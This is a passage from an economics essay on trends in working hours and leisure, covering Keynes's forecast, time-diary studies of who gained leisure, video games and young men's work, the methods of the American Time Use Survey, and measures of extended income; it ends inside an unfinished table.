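Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote rejected the tax explanation in 2005 partly for that reason. They credited unions and labour regulation, which gave Europeans long holidays and shorter weeks whether or not individual workers would have chosen them. People also value time off more when friends and family have it too, so a rule that covers everybody can lead workers to want more leisure than they would if they alone had the time off.

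Data on hours alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, which lead to opposite judgements of the same free time. In the tax example, people work less only because the tax keeps them from receiving the full value of their work. The person working 21.1 hours is worse off than the person working 28.6, by the equivalent of 14% of consumption. If unions and laws instead solved a coordination problem, the shorter European week could be a gain.

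Boppart and Krusell list other reasons why American hours held up. Women's employment rose steeply, the baby boomers reached their prime working years, and median wages barely grew, so most workers had little extra income to spend on time off. The tax explanation requires American taxes to have fallen, and they did fall in the 1980s, around the time hours stopped declining. Still, hours per American worker kept falling after the war, and women's employment cannot rise forever.

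Institutions explain the divergence in working hours between countries after 1970 better than preferences do, because preferences would have had to change within a generation to account for it. Preferences are the better explanation for the fall in hours since 1870, which happened in countries with very different laws, unions and taxes. However, Boppart and Krusell think that institutions respond to what people want over a long enough period, and a country that votes for five weeks of holiday may be taking its productivity gains as free time.

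### Keynes's forecast against the record

In 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He was right about growth. By the time of Ramey and Francis's study, American productivity was already 5.6 times its 1930 level, but leisure per person had risen by only 3%.

Keynes's fifteen-hour week looks unreachable by 2030. Germany had the shortest hours in the 2023 ranking, at 1,343 a year, or about 26 a week averaged over the whole year. With productivity 5.6 times higher, people would have had to take about two-thirds of the growth as shorter hours to get from the 48-hour week typical in the United States in 1920 to 15 hours. At the historical rate of one-fifth, the week would have fallen to about 34 hours. Boppart and Krusell call Keynes "wildly off quantitatively" but right about the direction.

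Weekly working hours per adult come much closer to Keynes's fifteen. In France, Italy, Spain and Belgium the average is only about an hour higher. Keynes wanted everyone to share the remaining work in short shifts, but this did not happen. In the high-income countries, about 55% of adults have jobs and work an average of 34.5 hours a week, while the rest, many of them students and pensioners, do no paid work. Men and women share paid work more evenly than in 1930, but the young and the old have largely dropped out of it.

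The rich are the hardest group to reconcile with Keynes's prediction. He expected people to work less once they had met their absolute needs, so the best-paid should have cut their hours first. In the United States, they instead went from working the shortest days to working the longest.

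## Who gained leisure, according to time diaries

Hours of paid work don't fully measure free time, because people also work at home. According to *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2006), working-age American adults did slightly more paid work in 2003 than in 1965 but had about five more hours of leisure a week, because they did less housework. The people with the least education gained the most leisure over those decades, while their wages fell behind everyone else's.

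### The gain since 1965

The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst combined five American diary surveys, from 1965–66, 1975–76, 1985, 1992–94 and 2003, the first year of ATUS. Their sample was 27,566 people aged 21 to 65 who had not retired. Over the period, Americans became older, better educated and less likely to have children, so Aguiar and Hurst also estimated how time use would have changed if these characteristics had stayed the same. They used four definitions of leisure, and the table gives the adjusted gain in weekly hours for each.

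| What counts as leisure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, socialising, relaxing, sport, gardening, pets and playing with children | +6.4 | +3.8 |
| The above, plus sleep, meals and personal care | +6.4 | +4.9 |
| The above, plus all other child care | +7.9 | +6.0 |
| Everything except paid work and unpaid household work | +7.9 | +7.7 |

Men's paid work, including commuting and breaks, fell by 11.6 hours a week, and their housework rose by 3.7. Women's housework fell by 11.1 hours, and their paid work rose by about three. In their published article, Aguiar and Hurst (2007) estimate that leisure rose by roughly six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women.

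GDP does not include the value of this time. At average wages, the gain under the definition that includes child care would be worth up to $6,500 a year per adult in 2003. But low-paid groups gained more hours than high-paid ones, so the figure fell to between $5,000 and $5,500, or 8% to 9% of GDP, when Aguiar and Hurst valued each group's hours at its own wage.

Valerie Ramey thought the gain was much smaller. In *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* (Ramey, 2007), she showed that much of the measured increase came from changes in how the surveys classified activities. Aguiar and Hurst had counted lunch and coffee breaks at work as paid work in the early surveys, but the 2003 survey's coders put them under eating and drinking. Aguiar and Hurst had suggested that breaks declined because unionised factory jobs disappeared. Excluding breaks from every survey reduces the fall in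 paid work for men and women together from 4.5 hours a week to 2.2. Yard work had also moved into the same category as gardening, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as leisure.

Ramey also objected to some of what they called leisure. She proposed classifying an activity by whether one could pay somebody else to do it and how much people enjoy it. In the 1985 survey, where people rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10, paid work scored 7, most physical care of children 6.4, and yard work 5. She concluded that looking after children and other adults, gardening and pet care belong with household work, while playing with children or reading to them is leisure. With these changes, men had gained one to four hours of leisure a week and women three to five.

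Ramey's argument about breaks is hard to dispute, because a lunch hour was no more leisure in 2003 than it had been before. Whether feeding a child counts as work is partly a matter of judgement. That choice affects the size of the average gain in leisure more than it affects which groups gained most, and her corrected figures still showed a wide gap between education groups.

### Less-educated men

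The table shows average weekly leisure, including sleep, meals, personal care and child care, for people with at most a high school education and for those with more. Aguiar and Hurst did not adjust these figures for changes in the population.

| Group | 1965 | 1985 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high school or less | 104.1 | 109.9 | 114.0 |
| Men, more than high school | 102.8 | 108.0 | 107.2 |
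| Women, high school or less | 110.1 | 115.7 | 116.5 |
| Women, more than high school | 108.6 | 112.0 | 112.0 |

In 1965, less-educated and better-educated men both spent about 52 hours a week on paid work, including commuting and breaks. By 2003, the less-educated men spent 37.5 hours and the better-educated men 43.4. The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny found a similar difference in leisure by education in British diaries.

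Part of the American gap could reflect changes in who belongs to each education group. The share of the sample with at most a high school education fell from 73% in 1965 to 42% in 2003, so the less-educated group became smaller and probably more disadvantaged. Aguiar and Hurst replied that leisure also became more unequal across the whole sample, regardless of education. The tenth of people with the least leisure gained almost nothing, while the 90th percentile rose by almost 13 hours a week. However, each diary covers only one day, so some of that spread reflects the difference between working days and days off.

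In *The Increase in Leisure Inequality* (2008), a follow-up with data to 2005, Aguiar and Hurst found that almost all of the average gain in leisure had come before 1985. After that, less-educated men continued to gain leisure, while better-educated men lost some.

Less-educated men gained the most leisure over these decades, though they were among the losers by income. Because their relative pay fell, they look more like the translator in the earlier labour-supply example than the person with the dividend.

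Many of the men with more leisure had no job. More than 97% of the non-retired men in the 1965 sample were employed, compared with 87% in 2003. In 2003, men without jobs had 29 more hours of leisure a week than men with jobs, so a ten-point fall in employment raises men's average leisure by about three hours. Aguiar and Hurst call this roughly 60% of the total increase, but they divide by a gain of five hours, which appears to be the figure for men and women together. Their table shows a gain of seven hours for men, which makes the share about 40%. If men gained only one to four hours, as Ramey estimates, the fall in employment could account for most or all of the increase.

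In the follow-up, employment trends accounted for less than half of the growth in the leisure gap after 1985. The rest came from differences among people with the same employment status, such as shorter working hours for less-educated men who still had jobs. The diaries don't show whether those men wanted shorter hours or could not get longer ones, or how many of the men without jobs were looking for one.

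### Video games and the value of a free hour

A man may work less because employers want less of his time, or because his free time has become more enjoyable. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, tried to measure how much more enjoyable free time had become for American men aged 21 to 30. They compared ATUS diaries from 2004–07 and 2014–17, leaving out full-time students under 25. They counted sleep, meals and personal care as leisure only beyond the first seven hours a day combined.

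Young men's paid work fell from 38.4 to 36.6 hours a week, and their leisure rose from 61.1 to 63.4. The time they spent on computers for fun, mostly playing games, rose by 2.8 hours, from 3.3 to 6.1, while their total leisure rose by only 2.3 hours. Among men aged 31 to 55, recreational computer time stayed at 2.1 hours.

This does not prove that games drew young men away from work, because men who lost their jobs for other reasons may have filled the time with games. To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated leisure Engel curves. An ordinary Engel curve relates spending on a good to income, while a leisure Engel curve relates time spent on one activity to total leisure.

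"Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men" sorts people by education, industry, region and period, and compares groups whose leisure changed by different amounts, for instance because the 2008 recession hit some industries and states harder than others. The method assumes that such shocks changed how much free time people had but not which activities they preferred. Young men with 1% more leisure spent about 2.5% more time on recreational computing, 1.2% more on television and films, 0.8% more on sleep, meals and personal care, and 0.5% more on socialising. Computing is therefore a "leisure luxury", an activity whose share grows as total leisure grows. Older men with 1% more leisure spent 1.4% more time on computing.

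The next step was to work out how much computing time would have grown if computers and games had not improved. The researchers took sleep, meals and personal care as their benchmark, on the assumption that technology had barely changed them. Time spent on these rose by 0.067 in logarithms, or about 7%. Computing responds 3.3 times as strongly to extra leisure, so it should have risen by 3.3 × 0.067, or 0.221. It actually rose by 0.604, which is about 85% in ordinary terms. They attributed the difference to better technology:

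0.604 − 0.221 = 0.383

Computing took up 7.8% of young men's leisure, so the improvement raised the value of leisure as a whole by much less. The researchers also needed to know how strongly leisure responds to the value of time, and put that elasticity at 1.19. The value of an extra free hour then rose by

0.078 × 0.383 / 1.19 = 0.025

or 2.5%. This reduces a young man's willingness to work as much as a 2.5% pay cut would, except that the pay cut leaves him worse off and the better games leave him better off. Earlier research suggests that a 1% change in pay changes hours worked by 0.86%, which implies a 2.2% fall in hours. Young men's hours actually fell by 4.5% and older men's by 1.5%. Better games would therefore account for nearly half of the young men's decline and almost three-quarters of the difference between the two groups.

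The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and an earlier draft, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017), gave a range of 1.5% to 3.0%. The three-quarters share is correct only if employers would have hired every young man willing to work. When the researchers applied the method to the 2008 recession, they attributed only about a tenth of the drop in young men's hours to games. The method also does not account for the possibility that games are habit-forming, which would make more time spent playing weaker evidence that players are better off.

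Young men spent less time on all their other leisure combined, even though their total leisure grew. This finding does not depend on the elasticities. Extra free time alone is unlikely to explain it, since people with more leisure normally spend more time on every broad kind of it.

Income statistics include part of this gain. Official price indices adjust for quality, and by that measure the price of video games and equipment fell by about 15% a year relative to other prices. Real income therefore reflects the cheaper games and equipment, but it counts the shorter working week only as lost pay. AI that makes entertainment much better could have the same effect, reducing hours and earnings even if no employer cut a job.

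### Housework and appliances

Technology had already saved people a great deal of time at home. Women aged 21 to 65 spent 24.7 hours a week on cooking and indoor chores in 1965 and 12.4 in 2003, according to Aguiar and Hurst. Men's time on these tasks rose from 2.0 hours to 3.5. Women's total household work, including shopping and repairs but not child care, fell from 34.8 hours to 22.2.

Some of the saved time went into jobs. The share of women in the sample with jobs rose from 48% to 74%. After adjustment for age, education and children, women with jobs gained 9.6 hours of leisure a week and women without jobs gained 10.2, but women as a whole gained only 6.0. Women with jobs had 21 fewer hours of leisure a week than those without, so women's move into paid work lowered their average leisure by about five and a half hours. A woman who started a job in these years may have lost leisure even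 though both groups gained it.

Aguiar and Hurst's explanation is a version of Becker's theory in which activities differ in how easily purchases can replace time. A microwave or a takeaway can replace an hour of cooking, but no purchase can replace the time it takes to watch a film. When wages rise or appliances get cheaper, people spend less time cooking and can do more paid work. When leisure goods get cheaper, people tend to take more leisure and work less. If the two effects are equally strong, paid work stays constant while housework falls and leisure rises, which is roughly what happened to the average American household after 1965.

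Much of the fall in women's household work seems to have come after most American homes already had running water, electricity and a refrigerator. With child care included, Aguiar and Hurst's figures show a fall of about nine hours a week after 1965, roughly half of the 19-hour fall that Ramey and Francis found over the whole century, though the two studies cover slightly different age groups.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household technology had replaced much of the work of husbands, children and servants, and that standards of cleanliness had risen, so housewives' hours fell far less than the machines allowed. Economists still disagree about how much appliances contributed to the later decline in housework, because women's wages were also rising and families were getting smaller.

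### Leisure in 2025

Americans aged 15 and over averaged 5.16 hours of leisure and sports a day in 2025, half of it watching television, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Men averaged 5.58 hours and women 4.76. The bureau's category covers sport, socialising, screens, reading, relaxing and related travel, but not sleep, meals or child care, so it is close to the narrowest of Aguiar and Hurst's definitions.

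| Age | Men, hours a day | Women, hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 6.83 | 4.43 |
| 20–24 | 4.78 | 4.56 |
| 25–34 | 5.01 | 3.99 |
| 35–44 | 4.09 | 3.70 |
| 45–54 | 4.67 | 3.93 |
| 55–64 | 5.58 | 4.86 |
| 65–74 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| 75 and over | 8.09 | 6.85 |

The bureau's *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026) also reports 5.8 hours of leisure for men and 5.0 for women, but these figures cover only people who had some leisure on the day surveyed.

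Women spent about 15 minutes a day more than men on paid work, household activities, shopping and caring for others combined, which explains only about a third of men's 49-minute lead in leisure. Half of the lead, about 25 minutes, is the extra time women spent sleeping and on personal care. If sleep, meals and personal care counted as leisure, as in Aguiar and Hurst's second definition, men's lead would shrink to 28 minutes.

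Time spent on games and computers rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025, and socialising fell from 41 minutes to 35. People aged 15 to 19 spent an hour and a half a day on games and computers.

People with more education still have less leisure. Among people aged 25 and over, those with a high school diploma and no college had 5.68 hours of leisure a day, and those with at least a bachelor's degree had 4.60. These figures are not adjusted for age, and older Americans have more leisure and less schooling.

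The bureau publishes leisure by weekly earnings only for full-time employees with a single job, in four groups of about equal size.

| Usual weekly earnings | Leisure and sports, hours a day |
|---|---|
| $840 or less | 4.20 |
| $841 to $1,320 | 4.43 |
| $1,321 to $2,020 | 4.05 |
| $2,021 or more | 3.71 |

The best-paid quarter had about half an hour less leisure a day than the lowest-paid quarter, or 3.4 hours a week. They spent almost an hour more a day on their main job, averaged over the whole week, and took much of that time from activities other than leisure. The second-lowest-paid quarter had the most leisure.

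Leisure time differs much less by pay among full-time workers than it does between people with and without jobs. Employed people averaged 4.17 hours of leisure a day and people without a job 6.66, a gap of more than 17 hours a week. The bureau's figure for people without a job combines retired people, students, full-time parents and the unemployed, so it includes both welcome and unwelcome free time.

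## Errors and gaps in measuring time

The half-hour gap in daily leisure between the best-paid and lowest-paid American employees comes from a telephone survey in which about 6,100 people each described a single day. Most of that method's flaws probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The usual alternative, asking people how many hours they work, has different flaws.

### How the American Time Use Survey works

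The Census Bureau runs ATUS for the Bureau of Labor Statistics and draws the sample from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. Each month it picks about 2,050 households that have finished their eighth and final CPS interview, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*. It picks extra Black and Hispanic households and extra households with children to get enough diaries to study those groups, as *Increasing the Usability of the American Time Use Survey* (2025) explains. It then chooses one person aged 15 or over at random from each household and assigns that person a day of the week. Each weekday gets 10% of the sample, and Saturday and Sunday get 25% each.

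An interviewer phones people the day after the one they have to describe. Someone assigned a Monday gets a call on Tuesday and, if they don't answer, on the following Tuesdays for up to eight weeks. The interviewer asks what they did from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., for how long and, for most activities, where and with whom. If they did two things at once, the interviewer records only the main one. People report 19 activities on average. The bureau throws out diaries with fewer than five activities, or with more than three hours that the person can't remember or won't describe.

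Two members of staff who did not conduct the interview then each assign the activities to a list of more than 400 codes, and a third settles any differences, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Data Dictionary* (2026). Finally, statisticians give every diary a weight, so that weekends count for two days in seven and each group counts according to its share of the population. The average time spent on activity j is

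T̄ⱼ = Σ wᵢTᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢ

where Tᵢⱼ is the time person i spent on the activity that day and wᵢ is the person's weight. People who spent no time on it count as zeros.

Because only one person per household keeps a diary, researchers cannot see whether a husband's extra leisure means more housework for his wife. One member of the public urged the bureau to interview every household member over 15. Woods and Denton (2025), in *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*, replied for the bureau that budgets and concerns about data quality ruled this out.

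### Diaries against remembered hours

In *The Overworked American* (1992), the economist Juliet Schor argued that Americans worked about a month more per year in 1987 than in 1969. But John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey's diary studies, published in 1997, showed total weekly work falling by at least six hours for both men and women between 1965 and 1985. Schor had relied mainly on the hours people reported in the Current Population Survey (CPS), so part of the dispute was about whether people know how long they work.

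Robinson and Bostrom (1994), in *The overestimated workweek?*, had already found systematic differences between the two methods. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) reports that recalled working hours exceed diary hours by 10% to 15%, and cites studies in which people overestimated their housework by up to 50%. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *The overestimated workweek revisited*, found an excess of 5% to 10% in ATUS and in a Belgian survey with week-long diaries, with most of the excess coming from people who claimed long hours.

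That last finding matters for inequality because, if people who say they work 60 hours really work 50, the well-paid work shorter weeks than surveys suggest. Jacobs (1998), in *Measuring time at work*, noted that such overreporting would cast doubt on CPS evidence that the share of Americans working more than 50 hours a week had grown since 1970. Kuhn and Lozano's finding that long hours spread among well-paid men also depends on what the men reported.

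Jacobs defended self-reported working hours. He found that a second measure of working time correlated well with them, and he attributed much of the apparent exaggeration to regression to the mean. If everyone worked exactly 40 hours but guessed badly, so that half said 50 and half said 30, diaries would show 40 for both halves. The people who said 50 would seem to exaggerate by ten hours, although the average answer would be exactly right. Such errors can explain why the excess is concentrated among people who claim long weeks, but they cancel out across people, so they cannot explain an excess in the average.

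In *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, Frazis and Stewart (2014) tested reported hours most directly, by comparing survey answers with time diaries from the same people. People overstated their hours when asked how much they usually work, and they overstated them more in ATUS than in the CPS. When CPS interviewers asked how many hours they had actually worked the week before, their answers were right on average. People probably think of a usual week as one without a dentist's appointment or a public holiday, which would make it longer than the average week.

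Exaggerated reports of working hours undermine Schor's claim that hours rose only if the exaggeration grew. If people always overstate their hours by 10%, a rise in reported hours still reflects a real rise. Time diaries are weak evidence on whether the exaggeration grew, because there were only a few surveys before 2003 and, as Ramey showed, their coders treated breaks at work differently. Diaries also contain memory errors. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that many people cannot recall what they did and may report what they usually do instead.

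Misreported hours also distort comparisons of hourly pay. Frazis and Stewart found in 2004 that women and college graduates overstate their hours in the CPS. A graduate who earns $1,500 a week and reports working 50 hours appears to make $30 an hour, but if she works 45, she makes $33.33. Correcting for this widens the measured gap in hourly pay between graduates and people with only a high school education, and narrows the gap in working hours.

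The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes four widely used series of weekly hours, which differ in both their levels and their long-term trends. IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours* reports that differences in survey design explain the gaps in levels but only part of the gaps in trends. The four series move similarly over booms and recessions, but they are less reliable for measuring a slow change, such as the hour or so over a decade that AI might produce.

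### Who answers the phone

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that an average of 35.7% of eligible people responded to the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) in 2021–23, when about 1,990 people were eligible each month. Its *American Time Use Survey Technical Note* gives a figure of roughly 7,700 interviews for 2024. If the number of eligible people has not changed, that implies a response rate of 32%, and the 6,100 interviews in 2025 imply about 26%. The bureau's *ATUS Overview* reports nearly 252,000 interviews from 2003 to 2024, or more than 11,000 a year.

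Those rates leave out people who did not respond to the CPS, from which the sample comes. The CPS response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026). Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* puts it at 64% in November 2025. If two-thirds of households complete the CPS and a quarter of the people selected from them complete a diary, the diaries come from about one in six of the households first approached.

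A low response rate makes averages less precise, but it biases them only if the people who don't respond spend their time differently. According to the bureau's page on *Household and establishment survey response rates*, response rates "don't relate well to nonresponse bias". ATUS weights correct for differences in sex, age, race, education and household type. They don't adjust directly for income or hours worked, so comparisons between rich and poor hold only if any bias in those is small.

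Most tests have found little nonresponse bias. Earp and Edgar found about the same employment rate among respondents and nonrespondents in 2014 data. Katharine Abraham and colleagues found little sign that busy people respond less, but found that people with weak ties to their community were harder to reach. ATUS respondents also volunteer more than nonrespondents, so the survey overstates volunteering. The bureau's documents contradict each other on people who work long hours. The supporting statement reports that a 2008 analysis found them harder to contact, while the *Summary of ATUS Nonresponse Bias Studies* lists no significant effect.

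All of these studies use data from 2014 or earlier, when more people responded. Brookings cites an estimate that bias may not appear until response falls below 30%, and response stayed above that level until about 2025. It also describes a study that matched the CPS to tax records and found that nonresponse has been related to income since 2020, which biases the survey's income figures upward.

If overworked high earners refuse to take part, the survey overstates leisure at the top. If poor people without work are missing, it understates leisure at the bottom, much of it unwanted. Both errors would make leisure look more equal than it is. The treatment of people who move is a particular worry for studying AI. Interviewers don't follow them, and the data dictionary lists a person who has moved out as ineligible, so the survey misses a worker who loses a job to AI and moves somewhere cheaper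 between the last CPS interview and the diary.

The government shutdown of autumn 2025 left another gap in the diaries. Interviewers made no calls from 1 October to 12 November, so there are no diaries for 30 September to 11 November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown*. Response was also unusually low afterwards, because people whose eight-week interview period overlapped with the shutdown had fewer chances to answer. Statisticians weighted the diaries from 12 November onwards to represent the whole quarter, which almost doubles the weight of a period containing Thanksgiving and Christmas. The bureau says time use has historically varied little by season, but it cannot quantify the effect. The missing weeks were also when furloughed federal employees had free time they had not chosen. Interviewing had previously stopped for a while in early 2020 because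 of the pandemic.

### Old earnings figures

Interviewers ask about pay only when someone has changed jobs or employment status since their last Current Population Survey interview, or when that interview produced no usable earnings figure. This applies to about 40% of employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For the rest, the earnings figure is two to five months old.

A translator whose employer halves her pay but keeps her on may appear in her old earnings group with her new hours. Errors like this mix the groups, which usually makes the difference in leisure between them look smaller. The bureau's table of leisure by earnings also leaves her out if she is self-employed or loses her job, so it is a poor source for finding people whom AI has harmed.

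### What counts as leisure, and what the diary misses

The effect of recording only the main activity is clearest for parents. Interviewers ask separately about care of children under 13, and in 2025 adults living with such children had at least one in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else, including 1.9 hours of leisure. In the published figures, a mother who watches television for an hour while listening for a toddler has an hour of leisure, the same as a childless colleague who spends an hour at the cinema. Employed adults with a child under six have only 3.2 hours of leisure a day in total, so much of it is probably also child care.

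The bureau has considered recording other simultaneous activities. A paper diary needs only another column for this, but a phone interviewer would have to ask "Were you doing anything else?" after each activity, and in tests people could not say how long the second activity had lasted. Until 2012, interviewers noted second activities that people mentioned without being asked. The bureau stopped that year because it judged the notes to be of little value.

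Time diaries probably miss phone use more than any other activity. Nineteen activities in 24 hours average about 76 minutes each, including sleep, so few people can be listing the two minutes they spent on messages in a queue. An hour spent scrolling through a phone in front of the television counts as television. Asking a chatbot a question while cooking likewise counts as cooking, though the bureau proposed in July 2026 to add questions about AI.

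Idle time at work mostly counts as work, which may distort comparisons between groups. In 2025, 51% of employed graduates aged 25 or over did some work at home on the days they worked, against 19% of those with only a high school diploma. If AI saves an hour for a graduate working at home, they can do the laundry or go for a run, and will probably record the hour that way. A receptionist who saves an hour has to stay at the desk and will probably record it as work. The diaries would then show only the graduate gaining time.

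The results also depend on which activities count as leisure. The published categories count dinner with friends as eating and drinking, and a business dinner as work. Pet care, including walking the dog, is a household activity, as are gardening and planning a party. Travel and waiting are classified with the activity they are for, so the drive to a stadium is leisure. When the bureau tested its questions, people thought activities done for their job included networking, which suggests that managers and professionals may report some sociable evenings as work. Eating and drinking took an average of 1.21 hours a day in 2025, and counting it as leisure would raise average leisure time from 5.16 hours to 6.37.

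### One day from each person

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 65.5% of employed people worked on an average day in 2025. The share was 81% on weekdays and 30% on weekend days. Because half of the diaries describe weekends, more than four in ten diaries from employed people contain no paid work. Those people have far more leisure that day than on an average day.

If everyone in a town has three hours of leisure on each of five working days and nine hours on each of two days off, they all have the same 33 hours a week. One-day diaries spread evenly over the week would still show five-sevenths of people with three hours and two-sevenths with nine. A researcher who treated each diary as a person's typical day would wrongly conclude that some people have three times as much leisure as others.

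A one-day diary may record either a working day or a day off. These balance out over many people, so group averages aren't affected, but measures of spread are, such as the share of people with very little leisure. One-day diaries also cannot show whether the same people are short of time week after week. The Belgian survey's seven-day diaries partly solve these problems, but a week still misses holidays and seasonal work, and recording seven days takes people much more effort.

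Each person also takes part only once, so researchers cannot follow one accountant from before she had an AI system to a year after. They can still compare people in jobs that use AI with people in other jobs.

### How large a change the survey can detect

Suppose researchers multiply each person's leisure on the diary day by seven to get a weekly figure, and that these figures have a standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average, of 30.4 hours. The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce between two groups that are really the same. With n people in each group it is

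SE = 30.4 × √(2/n)

By convention, researchers treat a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors.

| Diaries in each group | Standard error, hours a week | Smallest difference that counts as real |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.92 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.36 | 2.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.78 | 1.5 |
| 6,300 | 0.54 | 1.1 |

Suppose AI saves workers in some occupations 3.8% of a 40-hour week, or 1.5 hours, and they take all of it as leisure while everyone else's leisure stays the same. With 1,000 diaries in each group, researchers would find a significant difference only about one time in five. For an 80% chance of finding one, they would need about 6,300 diaries in each group, or 12,600 in total, which is more than all the interviews in 2025, including those with retired people. Workers would probably take only part of the saved time as leisure, so the effect would be even smaller.

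Weighting makes differences harder to detect. Half of the diaries describe weekends, which are only two-sevenths of the week, so statisticians have to count each weekday diary two and a half times as heavily as a weekend one. By the usual approximation, 1,000 diaries weighted this way are worth about 845 equally weighted ones, and the smallest detectable difference rises from 2.7 hours to 2.9. Weights for nonresponse and for the oversampling of households with children raise it further. Comparing how leisure changed in two groups between two years is harder still, because all four averages contain chance error. With 1,000 diaries behind each average, the smallest detectable difference is 3.8 hours.

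In the 2025 figures, the best-paid quarter of full-time employees had 3.4 hours less leisure a week than the lowest-paid quarter. By the same arithmetic, if each quarter contained about 600 diaries and the spread were as large as assumed here, a gap of that size would be on the border of what chance could produce.

Researchers usually respond by pooling several years. The bureau publishes combined files for this purpose because, according to its page on the *ATUS 2003-2025 Multi-Year Microdata Files*, time use changes slowly. Three years with 1,000 diaries per group would lower the threshold to about 1.5 hours. But AI use at work has changed a great deal within three years, so a pooled average would mix people who had barely tried it with people who use it all day.

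For paid work alone, the CPS detects small changes better than a one-day diary does. It reaches about 42,500 households a month, and the hours people report for the past week don't swing between zero and a full day as they do in a one-day diary. But the CPS doesn't measure what people do with the hours they stop working.

A larger ATUS would help, but Woods and Denton wrote in December 2025 that the budget did not allow one. The bureau is developing an online diary, and 800 people tried a version of it in a pilot study. In an earlier test, people's answers differed between the web and the phone. Switching to the online diary could therefore make measured leisure jump even if people's lives had not changed, much as reclassifying lunch breaks did in 2003. The bureau has not set a date for the switch.

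### Other countries, and the wait for results

ATUS is the world's only annual, nationally representative diary survey. At least 32 other countries collect time-use data, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which designed its activity codes so that researchers can compare countries "at broad levels". Most other countries run their surveys several years apart, and many don't cover the whole year. A survey run only in spring would miss the summer holidays, and Europeans have taken a large part of their gains in time as summer holidays. Differences in method, such as the use of paper diaries with a column for second activities, could also make one country's people look busier than another's.

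Comparing how AI affects leisure in France and the United States, for example, would require time diaries from before and after adoption in both countries. If a survey runs only once every several years, the last one may predate chatbots and the next may come after most offices have adopted them, with no data in between to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes.

Even in the United States, the figures are published late. The bureau releases its annual and quarterly results together once a year. It published the 2025 results on 25 June 2026, almost 18 months after the first diary day they cover. On the same timetable, results from the January 2026 diaries will appear in mid-2027.

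## Measures that combine time with income

Few American surveys record both the income and the time use of everyone in a household, so researchers usually estimate whichever is missing. They use diaries to work out how time use varies with age, education, marriage, children and working hours, then predict how each adult in an income or spending survey spends their time. The predictions describe a typical week, which avoids the main weakness of one-day diaries, but they miss whatever makes a household unusual for its type.

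### Adding unpaid work to income

Extended income is money income plus the value of unpaid household work. Gautham and Folbre (2026), in *Household Production Time and Inequality in Material Living Standards in the U.S.*, calculated it as

E = Y/√(A + K) + wH/√(A + 2K)

Y is the household's yearly cash income before tax, H is the hours of unpaid work its adults do in a year, including active child care, and w is the median hourly wage of a housekeeper. A and K are the numbers of adults and children. The square roots adjust for household size, since four people living together need more than one person does but less than four times as much. Children count double in the second term because they receive all of the child care and benefit from the housework at least as much as adults do.

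If two couples each have two children and do 50 hours of unpaid work a week, that work is worth $39,000 a year at a housekeeper's wage of $15 an hour, or about $15,900 after the size adjustment. If the couples earn $80,000 and $160,000, their adjusted incomes are $40,000 and $80,000, and their extended incomes are $55,900 and $95,900. The richer couple has twice the cash income but only 1.7 times the extended income. Unpaid hours vary much less than earnings, so extended income was more equal than cash income in every year that Gautham and Folbre studied.

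The cushion has become thinner, however. The table shows their results for 1965 to 2018, after inflation.

| | Cash income | Extended income |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +69% | +40% |
| Median | +46% | +22% |
| 10th percentile | +29% | Slight fall |
| 90th percentile as a multiple of the 10th | 6.2 → 8.8 | 3.2 → 5.3 |

Unpaid work fell from 58 hours a week per household to 44. In 1965 it made up 56% of extended income for households near the 10th percentile and 21% for those near the 90th, so a fall of about a quarter in its value reduced the poorer households' extended income by a much larger share. That explains about a sixth of the growth in the gap between them, and faster growth of cash income at the top explains the rest. Single parents' hours of unpaid work fell by an especially large amount. Their spending rose 46%, slightly more than married parents' 42%, but with unpaid work included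 both groups gained 26%.

Gautham and Folbre value housework by the hours spent on it and leave out its results. If a dishwasher replaces an hour at the sink, extended income falls by an hour of a housekeeper's pay, although the plates are just as clean. An AI system that halved a family's paperwork would likewise make the family look poorer unless they used the time for paid work or other chores. Gautham and Folbre think technology has less scope to raise productivity in homes than in firms, and they point out that nobody has a feasible way to measure productivity at home. Still, some of the apparent stagnation among poor households must come from appliances and ready meals reducing their hours of housework.

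### Households that differ in what they get done

Counting everyone's unpaid cooking and child care at the same wage almost automatically lowers measured inequality. In *Inferring Inequality with Home Production*, Boerma and Karabarbounis (2021) instead let households differ in how productive they are at home, and found that unpaid work makes living standards more unequal.

They inferred productivity from people's choices. In their model a household decides how to divide its time between a job and two kinds of unpaid work. Cooking and cleaning are equally productive everywhere, though some people dislike them more. Productivity in child care and similar work varies between households and follows from

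z/w = k × (wh/c)^(1/(φ−1))

where z is the household's productivity in care, w its after-tax wage, h its hours of care, c its spending and k a constant. The parameter φ measures how easily purchases can replace home-made services. If φ is above one, a household that devotes many hours to care, given its wage and spending, must be good at it.

*Inferring Inequality with Home Production*, an earlier draft (Boerma and Karabarbounis, 2017), illustrates this with two households that earn $20 an hour and pay no tax, with φ set to 2.33.

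| | Household 1 | Household 2 |
|---|---|---|
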